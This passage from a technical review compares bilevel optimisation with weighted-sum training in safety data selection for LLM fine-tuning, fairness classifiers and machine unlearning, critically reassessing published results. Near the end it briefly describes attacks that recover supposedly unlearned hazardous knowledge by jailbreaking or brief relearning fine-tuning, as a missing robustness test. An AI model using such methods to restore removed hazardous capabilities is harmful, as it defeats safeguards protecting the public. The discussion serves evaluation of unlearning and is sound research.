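| Full penalty | 0.44 | −0.11 | 1.54 | 0.21 |
| Without the value function | 0.05 | 0.07 | 1.77 | 0.01 |
| F_x alone | 1.00 | −0.36 | 1.86 | 1.02 |

The last row is close to the Nash point, where FairBiNN's printed loop also ends. Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2025) study this version in *Beyond Value Functions* under the name PBGD-Free. They give their own counterexample, F = x² + 10y with G = (y − x + 1)². The follower picks y = x − 1, so the solution is x = −5, where F = −35. PBGD-Free stops at x = 0, where F is about −10.

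They prove that the method does converge if F is nearly flat in y around the best response, which makes the omitted term small. They argue that this condition holds when the upper level trains a pretrained language model on human preferences and the lower level fits a small output head to example answers. PBGD-Free converged faster than the full methods in that setting. *Efficient Penalty-Based Bilevel Methods (2025)* extends the analysis to problems whose constraints link x and y.

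### Choosing fine-tuning data for language models

The penalty method is well suited to data selection. The leader's variables are only the weights of the training examples, and the weighted training loss does not matter in itself, so a solution off the Pareto front is acceptable.

SEAL, by Shen and colleagues, learns example weights intended to give the fine-tuned model a low loss on safe responses. It trains two copies of the model, one on the weighted examples plus the safe data and the other on the weighted examples only. For each sampled example, the algorithm compares the loss under the two copies. It lowers the example's weight if the first copy has the higher loss, because fitting that example then conflicts with fitting the safe data.

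Shen and colleagues' language-model experiments mostly use a lighter version without the second copy. It assumes that a large enough model could fit every example perfectly, which would make the value function zero for all weights. The update to an example's weight then depends only on how badly the safety-trained model fits that example. Fully minimising over the weights would put nearly all the weight on whichever example has the lowest loss. Shen and colleagues avoid this by ranking the examples by weight and keeping a fixed share, usually 80%.

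The SEAL experiments fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and Merlinite-7B with LoRA, and all the weights of Pythia-2.8B. The training set mixed 90,000 ordinary instructions with 22,000 potentially unsafe ones. GPT-4 compared each model's answers with those of a model fine-tuned on the full training set, so a 50% win rate means no difference. On a set of harmful requests, Llama-3 had a win rate of 69.3% with SEAL, 56.3% with a random 80% of the data, and 64.5% with a few added safety examples. On Merlinite, adding safety examples did slightly better than SEAL, 62.9% against 61.5%.

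Smaller models can do the ranking. The table shows gains in win rate, in percentage points, for Merlinite-7B when Pythia-2.8B or the 3.8-billion-parameter Phi-3 chose the data:

| Data used | Hours to rank | Hours to fine-tune | Safety | Original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, ranked by Phi-3 | 20 | 13 | +19.1 | +5.8 |
| 80%, ranked by Pythia | 14 | 13 | +15.7 | +4.8 |
| 80%, random | 0 | 13 | +5.0 | +5.0 |
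| 20%, ranked by Pythia | 14 | 3 | +14.5 | +4.7 |
| 20%, random | 0 | 3 | +15.2 | +2.9 |

Ranking clearly helps when most of the data is kept. When only 20% was kept, a model fine-tuned on a random sample was as safe after 3 hours as one fine-tuned on the ranked sample after 17, presumably because less fine-tuning does less damage to the safety training. Fine-tuning on all the data took 16 hours. The model fine-tuned on the ranked sample still did better on the original task. When the fine-tuning data contained nothing harmful, SEAL gained only about 1.5 points on average.

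Pan and colleagues' ScaleBiO, which dates from about the same time, learns one weight per data source instead of one per example.

A selector that removes an unsafe answer also removes the question. Xiao, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Bilevel Data Curation for LLM Fine-tuning*, keep some of the questions and have the current model write new answers during training. The upper level is the loss on a small trusted dataset, and the lower level again fits weighted examples. They compare this with direct mixing, which is a weighted sum of the two losses. The table gives the loss on trusted data held out from training, where the online versions rewrite answers to 10% of the questions:

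| Method | Pythia-1B | Llama-3-8B | Hours for Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | 1.41 | 0.84 | 10.5 |
| Bilevel selection, fixed answers | 1.38 | 0.80 | 11.8 |
| One new answer per question | 1.34 | 0.78 | 13.8 |
| Five new answers per question | 1.32 | 0.76 | 30.5 |

Selection with fixed answers added only about 12% to the running time on Llama, because it also leaves out the second copy. The method is justified by the same assumption of a perfect fit, but the fine-tuned Llama models still had losses of 0.84 to 0.89 on the lower-level data. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that without this assumption one may have to estimate the lowest loss and subtract it, which requires the extra training again.

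The theorem that selection beats mixing holds only when the weight on the lower-quality data exceeds a threshold. With a small enough weight, mixing also comes close to the lowest possible loss on the trusted data. The experiments tested mixing with only two weights, one of which left out the trusted data, so they don't show how well a tuned weighted sum would do.

### When the follower has a safety constraint of its own

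In reinforcement learning, the follower can be a policy that maximises reward within a cost limit, as in Safe RLHF. The leader then sets the reward and cost functions, for example by fitting them to people's judgements of the trained policy's behaviour. Researchers have applied penalty methods to bilevel reinforcement learning, but mainly for policies without constraints. With constraints, the follower's problem may have several optimal policies and several valid multipliers, and conditions like PL are hard to establish.

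In *Constrained Bilevel Reinforcement Learning via Approximate Lower-Level Responses*, Saxena and Aggarwal (2026) define the follower's response as the policy that a fixed training algorithm returns, and the leader minimises its expected loss under that policy. Their method uses neither a penalty nor a hypergradient.

To get a gradient, the method replaces every reward and cost that the algorithm receives with a weighted coin flip. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, a reward of 0.5 becomes +2 with probability 0.625 and −2 with probability 0.375. The average is still 0.5, so the follower's training stays unbiased. The leader's variables now affect training only through the probabilities of the coin flips. Multiplying the leader's loss by the derivative of the log-probability of all the flips then gives an unbiased estimate of how those variables affect the loss through training. This avoids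 differentiating through the follower's updates or computing an inverse Hessian.

The method requires that, for every choice of reward and cost, some policy satisfies the limit with a fixed margin to spare. It also needs on the order of ε⁻⁸ samples to reach an accuracy of ε at both levels, so halving ε multiplies this bound by 256. The coin flips add noise because, in the example, they turn a reward of 0.5 into +2 or −2.

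## Do bilevel methods beat weighted sums in experiments?

Researchers have reported gains for bilevel methods over weighted sums in fairness and unlearning. Most of their experiments changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell whether the bilevel formulation caused the gains.

### What a fair comparison needs

Both methods should train the same network with the same amount of compute, and the comparison should cover the whole trade-off curve. Comparing a single pair of points can mislead even when the numbers are correct. In the running example, the bilevel solution has a G two thirds lower than the weighted sum at λ = 1, but the weighted sum at λ = 2.16 reaches the same G with a lower F.

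Both methods should also get the same amount of tuning. Suppose two methods are equally good, and their scores vary randomly between runs, following a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. On average, the best of five runs is 1.16σ above the mean and the best of twenty is 1.87σ above it. A researcher who tries twenty settings for the new method and five for the old one will therefore see a spurious gain of about 0.7σ on average. Picking the best model on the test data also inflates its score, so researchers should choose settings on separate validation data. They also need several random seeds to estimate σ and judge whether a small gap is more than noise.

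### FairBiNN against a weighted sum

Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues compared the bilevel method FairBiNN directly with a weighted sum on two datasets. On UCI Adult, the network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and the protected attribute is gender. On Heritage Health, which covers about 51,000 patients, it predicts an index of ten-year mortality, and the protected attribute is age, in nine groups. Both methods used the same architecture, number of parameters and optimisation settings. They varied FairBiNN's trade-off parameter and the weighted sum's λ to get a range of models.

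The FairBiNN paper compares its bilevel method with a weighted sum on two datasets, Adult and Heritage Health, by plotting accuracy against the difference between groups in the rate of positive predictions. FairBiNN had the better curve on both. On Adult, its lead was largest where the difference between groups was smallest, and on Heritage Health it was well ahead over the whole range. An epoch took nearly the same time with either method on each dataset. However, the paper doesn't report how many values of λ were tried, how many seeds were used for these curves, or whether the learning rate was tuned for the weighted sum.

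The weighted sum's curve on Heritage Health was erratic, which suggests that its training runs stopped short of their minimum or varied a lot between seeds. With exact minimisation, raising λ never raises G. If θ₁ minimises F + λ₁G and θ₂ minimises F + λ₂G, with λ₂ > λ₁, then each does at least as well as the other on its own sum, and adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(G(θ₂) − G(θ₁)) ≤ 0. The plots show accuracy and decision rates instead of F and G, which adds some noise, but the swings were large. A better learning rate or more seeds might have closed part of the gap.

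Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues also compared the prediction loss F on its own, which on the Adult dataset was about 0.23 for FairBiNN at epoch 200 and about 0.26 for the weighted sum. The lower F doesn't show that FairBiNN reached a better trade-off, because a network can usually lower F by giving up fairness.

The weighted sum's global minimiser has the lowest possible F + λG, so a network whose F is 0.03 lower must have a G at least 0.03/λ higher. The paper doesn't make clear whether 0.23 and 0.26 are training losses. If they are, either FairBiNN was less fair at that epoch or the weighted-sum run had not reached its global minimum. A plot of G at the same epochs would have helped to tell which. Weak pressure towards fairness is a plausible reason for FairBiNN's low F, since its fairness layers learn far more slowly than its other layers.

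Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues used the five seeds in a separate comparison with seven published fairness methods. For each setting, they report the mean accuracy over the five runs and the largest disparity in any of them. The worst case is useful to know, but the pair may not describe any actual model. If one run had 85% accuracy and a disparity of 0.05 and another had 81% and 0.01, they would report 83% and 0.05. Their plot also shows only the Pareto-optimal points that appeared during training, selected from many candidates.

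FairBiNN clearly outperformed the other methods on Adult and was close to the best on Heritage Health. The seven rivals are mostly adversarial or representation-learning methods, and none minimises the plain sum of the prediction loss and FairBiNN's fairness loss, so this comparison is not evidence against weighted sums. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, one rival penalises the fairness gap directly. FairBiNN's trade-off there was competitive for one of the three attributes and, according to the paper, more balanced overall.

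A test on about 400 basketball players shows why a single fairness metric isn't enough. The task was to predict whether a player earned more than the median, with nationality as the protected attribute. FairBiNN was 77.1% accurate, against 71.5% for the strongest competing method, and its gap in positive-prediction rates between nationality groups was smaller, at 0.34 percentage points against 0.7. But its gap in true-positive rates, which FairBiNN isn't trained to reduce, was much larger, at 12.8 points against 0.7.

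### FairBiNN as a rival's baseline

In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (June 2026) tested FairBiNN against their own method, GFB, which is also bilevel. GFB's lower level fits the last layers of a classifier, and its upper level shapes the features those layers receive so that borderline cases lie near the cut-off of the fairest classifier. After training, GFB gives each group its own cut-off, so a developer can change the trade-off between fairness and accuracy without retraining.

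The comparison also included three other methods. YOTO trains one network on the weighted sum F + λG, drawing a random λ at each step and giving it to the network as an input. EPO is a single-level method that aims for a chosen ratio between the losses. FairBayes trains for accuracy alone and then adjusts the cut-offs for each group.

Sakata and Fukuchi ran every method with ten trade-off settings and five seeds on two image datasets (CelebA and UTKFace) and two tabular ones (Adult and COMPAS). They scored the curves by hypervolume, for which higher is better. They also report an inverted hypervolume, the area between the best possible corner and a method's points, which grows when a method produces poor models. Each cell gives the hypervolume and then the inverted one:

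| | FairBiNN | YOTO | EPO | FairBayes | GFB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.69 / 0.38 | 0.61 / 0.32 | 0.77 / 0.46 | 0.73 / 0.26 | 0.82 / 0.23 |
| UTKFace | 0.89 / 0.26 | 0.75 / 0.16 | 0.85 / 0.44 | 0.82 / 0.16 | 0.86 / 0.10 |
| Adult | 0.76 / 0.35 | 0.65 / 0.43 | 0.72 / 0.48 | 0.79 / 0.25 | 0.80 / 0.25 |
| COMPAS | 0.84 / 0.22 | 0.64 / 0.37 | 0.82 / 0.22 | 0.76 / 0.17 | 0.82 / 0.14 |

FairBiNN has the highest hypervolume on UTKFace and COMPAS, though its lead on COMPAS is small compared with its standard deviation across seeds (0.07). On Adult, the dataset on which Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues reported their clearest win, it comes third, and one of the methods ahead of it ignores fairness during training.

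FairBiNN beats YOTO, the weighted-sum baseline, on hypervolume on all four datasets. But YOTO is a weak substitute for a tuned weighted sum. Sakata and Fukuchi note that a YOTO network typically has to be about twice as wide to match models trained separately for each λ. They trained ten FairBiNN models for each curve but only one YOTO model, and they did not include ten separately trained weighted sums, which would have been the natural comparison. On CelebA, ten FairBiNN runs would take over six hours, while YOTO trains in about half an hour.

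GFB has a lower inverted hypervolume than FairBiNN on every dataset. This overstates GFB's practical advantage, because a developer can discard dominated models after checking them on validation data. The measure also penalises methods that cover a wide range, because Sakata and Fukuchi rescale both axes to run from 0 to 1 and place the reference corner at least 1/9 beyond the best values. A model with no disparity and a rescaled accuracy of 0.2 then adds an area of about 0.10, even if no other model dominates it. FairBiNN's curves do extend to lower disparities than GFB's on UTKFace and COMPAS.

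Sakata and Fukuchi also tuned the methods unevenly. They chose GFB and FairBayes models by hypervolume on validation data, which is close to the final measure, but chose YOTO models by validation loss. They don't describe how they chose FairBiNN models.

### A stricter protocol, without FairBiNN

Petrulionyte, Mairal and Arbel (2026), in *Directly Optimizing Mean Demographic Parity for Nonlinear Regression*, discuss FairBiNN but do not test it. They study sensitive attributes that are continuous and have many dimensions, such as the demographic make-up of a town, while FairBiNN's loss compares separate groups. Their protocol is still a good model for comparing methods.

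The goal is for the average prediction to stay the same whatever the value of the sensitive attribute A. The fairness loss, DPVar, is the variance of that average across values of A. Because the average changes as the model trains, a lower-level regression estimates it, while the upper level minimises the prediction error plus α times DPVar. FBO solves this problem with a closed-form hypergradient, and ITD solves it by backpropagating through a few steps of the regression.

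The upper level is therefore a weighted sum. The lower level measures G, and neither loss has priority. With two groups in proportions p and 1 − p, DPVar is p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the group averages. A developer could compute this directly, which would reduce the method to ordinary weighted-sum training.

Petrulionyte and colleagues began with 105 public regression tasks and chose 21 by fixed rules before training any fairness method. They built the sensitive attributes from ordinary columns of each dataset. They tried at most 90 configurations of each method trained by gradient descent. They picked configurations on validation data, used the test data only for the final scores, and repeated everything with 11 seeds. For each of three limits on DPVar, they counted how often each method had the lowest test error among those that met the limit.

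ITD won most often at all three limits. FBO came second at the tightest and loosest limits, and narrowly lost second place to a single-level penalty at the middle one. The bilevel methods did this with half as many labelled examples for the prediction error, because the other half went to the regression. On real data from 1,994 US communities, FBO, ITD and a simple linear method were among the best over most of the range.

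The bilevel methods penalise the measure of dependence on A that is used to rank the methods, while the single-level methods penalise other measures. The experiment therefore shows mainly that it helps to optimise the measure used for evaluation. In a simulation where the true DPVar was known, two of the single-level methods failed because they detect only linear relationships, and the simulated bias was nonlinear.

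### BLUR on news, books and hazardous knowledge

Reisizadeh and colleagues tested BLUR on three unlearning benchmarks. In one of them, MUSE, a Llama-2-7B model trained on news articles or the Harry Potter books must forget part of that text. The benchmark measures how much of the forgotten text the model can still recite word for word, and how many questions it answers about the forgotten text and about the retained text. A fourth score, privacy leakage, reflects how easily an attacker can tell that the forgotten text was in the training data. Zero is ideal, large negative values mean that traces of the text remain, and large positive values mean that the model has unlearned too much and assigns the text a conspicuously low probability.

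The main single-level rival is NGDiff, or normalised gradient difference, by Bu and colleagues. It scales the gradients of both losses to unit length and adds them:

θ ← θ − η(∇F/‖∇F‖ + ∇G/‖∇G‖)

NGDiff uses a weighted sum whose weight changes at every step. Unless the two gradients are exactly opposed, a small enough step lowers both losses. At the split-parameter solution of the running example, a step with η = 0.1 lowers F from 1.80 to 1.66 and G from 0.16 to 0.12. Nothing in NGDiff's update moves it along the Pareto front once it gets there, whereas BLUR continues towards the end where G is lowest.

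The results on the news articles were:

| | Word-for-word recall | Knowledge of forgotten text | Privacy leakage | Knowledge of retained text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.4 | 63.9 | −99.8 | 55.2 |
| Retrained without the text | 20.8 | 33.1 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 43.9 | 109.4 | 37.5 |
| SimNPO | 6.7 | 46.2 | 62.6 | 35.9 |
| NGDiff | 0.0 | 35.7 | 109.5 | 41.8 |
| BLUR | 0.0 | 29.0 | 109.5 | 46.7 |

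Reisizadeh and colleagues claim that BLUR is 19% better at unlearning and 11.7% better at preserving utility than the best competing methods. Both percentages are relative to NGDiff's scores. BLUR scores 29.0 on knowledge of the forgotten text, 6.7 points below NGDiff's 35.7, and 46.7 on knowledge of the retained text, 4.9 points above NGDiff's 41.8.

The gain on the retained text is an improvement, since all methods scored well below the retrained model's 55.0. Whether the gain on forgetting is also an improvement depends on the goal. If the model should behave as though it had never seen the articles, the target is the retrained model's 33.1, and NGDiff is closer to it than BLUR. A model that knows less than the retrained one has lost knowledge it could have picked up elsewhere. By the privacy score, BLUR also overshot as badly as NGDiff and NPO. On the Harry Potter books, BLUR kept the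 most knowledge of the retained text, scoring 52.7 against 49.3 for SimNPO, and every method scored zero on the forgotten text.

The WMDP benchmark consists of multiple-choice questions on hazardous topics. For this test, Reisizadeh and colleagues used the 7-billion-parameter model Zephyr and measured general knowledge with MMLU:

| | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.7 | 44.0 | 58.1 |
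| RMU | 31.2 | 28.2 | 57.1 |
| BLUR with RMU's losses | 26.9 | 26.6 | 57.0 |
| NPO | 42.5 | 28.3 | 40.0 |
| BLUR with NPO's losses | 27.6 | 26.5 | 48.4 |

The paper claims a 16.6% gain over RMU, but the table doesn't give that number. Accuracy is 13.8% lower than RMU's on biosecurity and 5.7% lower on cybersecurity. Average accuracy across the two is 9.9% lower, which matches the 10% in the paper's appendix.

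Relative changes in accuracy are also hard to interpret here because guessing among four answers already scores 25%. It is more informative to measure how much of the original model's lead over guessing each method removes. On biosecurity, RMU removes 84% of that lead and BLUR with the same losses removes 95%. On cybersecurity, the figures are 83% and 92%. The two methods score practically the same on general knowledge, so BLUR did improve on RMU on this test.

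The third benchmark, TOFU, uses 200 invented authors with 20 questions about each, and the model has to forget 5% or 10% of them. Here BLUR and NPO used the same forget loss, learning rate and exponent in that loss, so this is the cleanest comparison in the paper:

| | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.51 |
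| SimNPO | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.005 | 0.58 |
| BLUR | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.55 |

Forget quality is the p-value of a statistical test for a difference between the unlearned model and one never trained on the authors. If the two were indistinguishable, the p-value would be equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the increase from 0.40 to 0.80 means little. The increase from 0.08 to 0.91 is more suggestive, but Reisizadeh and colleagues report no repeated runs. SimNPO forgets less than BLUR but keeps more utility, so neither is better on both measures.

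### Do the gradients really conflict?

Reisizadeh and colleagues justify the bilevel formulation partly by the conflict they found between the forget and retain gradients on the news articles. The cosine of the angle between the gradients was mostly negative with NPO at fixed weights of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2, and also with a simpler forget loss. When they measured how each update affected the two losses, they found that the updates kept switching between favouring forgetting and favouring retention. They argue from this that a fixed weight can't prioritise the losses properly.

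The conflict is weak evidence against weighted sums, since the two gradients are also opposed at every Pareto-optimal compromise. The switching is also weak evidence. Near the minimum of the weighted sum, the combined gradient is small and mostly batch noise, so an update may lower one loss at one step and the other at the next. BLUR looks steadier in the plot because its update is constructed so that its inner product with ∇G is β‖∇G‖² at every step, whatever the data.

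### Replication and lasting forgetting

Few researchers other than the inventors have rerun these methods. Sakata and Fukuchi did so for FairBiNN, but they were promoting a rival method. The closest equivalent for BLUR is a comparison by Toufikuzzaman and colleagues, in which a version of BLUR did worse than their own method, BLADE, on the Harry Potter books.

A low score right after unlearning doesn't show that the knowledge is gone. Reisizadeh and colleagues cite earlier work in which attackers recovered supposedly forgotten information by jailbreaking a model or by relearning (briefly training it on related text). They report neither test for BLUR. If a short round of fine-tuning restored BLUR's biosecurity score from 27% to near its original 64%, its lead of a few points over RMU would have no practical value. The relearning test is especially relevant when forgetting gets strict priority,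 because the argument for that priority is that incomplete removal is unacceptable.

### What could have caused the gains

Nesting defines a bilevel method, but two of the main experiments don't use it. The loop printed in the FairBiNN paper leaves out the follower's response, and so does Sakata and Fukuchi's version, which also alternates between the two sets of layers. BLUR has no inner loop, and its projection amounts to a weighted sum whose weight changes at every step. Any gains in these experiments must therefore come from something other than nesting.

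GFB uses a hypergradient, and it beat FairBayes on hypervolume on all four datasets. Both methods adjust the cut-offs in the same way, but GFB also adds a new loss, so its advantage may come from the loss rather than the nesting. Testing the effect of nesting alone would require training all the layers together on GFB's upper-level loss. For OFMU, the equivalent control would skip the inner steps on G and train only on F plus the gradient penalty.

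For FairBiNN, the split of the parameters is a more likely cause. Yazdani-Jahromi and colleagues varied the position, number and type of the fairness layers, and the results changed noticeably. Going from one fairness layer to three lowered their score for the whole trade-off curve from 0.411 to 0.349 on Adult and raised it from 0.492 to 0.531 on Heritage Health. The main experiments used one layer for Adult and three for Heritage Health, so FairBiNN had an extra setting that suited each dataset. All of these variants keep FairBiNN's training loop. A control would restrict a weighted sum's fairness gradient to the same layers and give those layers their own learning rate.

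FairBiNN also gives each loss its own Adam optimiser, so the scale of a loss has little effect on the size of its updates. With one optimiser for the sum, a loss with small gradients has little influence unless λ is chosen to compensate. A weighted sum could get the same benefit by normalising the two gradients before adding them, as NGDiff does.

Projection and adaptive weighting are the best candidates for explaining BLUR's results. The TOFU comparison with NPO comes closest to isolating their effect, but it tests only one fixed weight, λ = 1. Reisizadeh and colleagues did sweep the weight on the news articles, but with the simpler forget loss, which is a weak baseline because it has no lower bound. They used several weights with NPO only to measure gradient conflict. Sweeping NPO's weight and measuring both forgetting and retention would show whether BLUR reaches trade-offs that no fixed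 weight can.

Tuning could explain much of the difference on the news articles. Reisizadeh and colleagues searched over BLUR's settings but mostly kept the published settings for the other methods. They found that a learning rate of 0.00001 was too low for BLUR to both forget the articles and preserve utility, so they raised it to 0.000025. They ran NPO at 0.00001. They ran NGDiff at the higher rate but kept it constant, although Bu and colleagues designed the method to adapt its learning rate during training.
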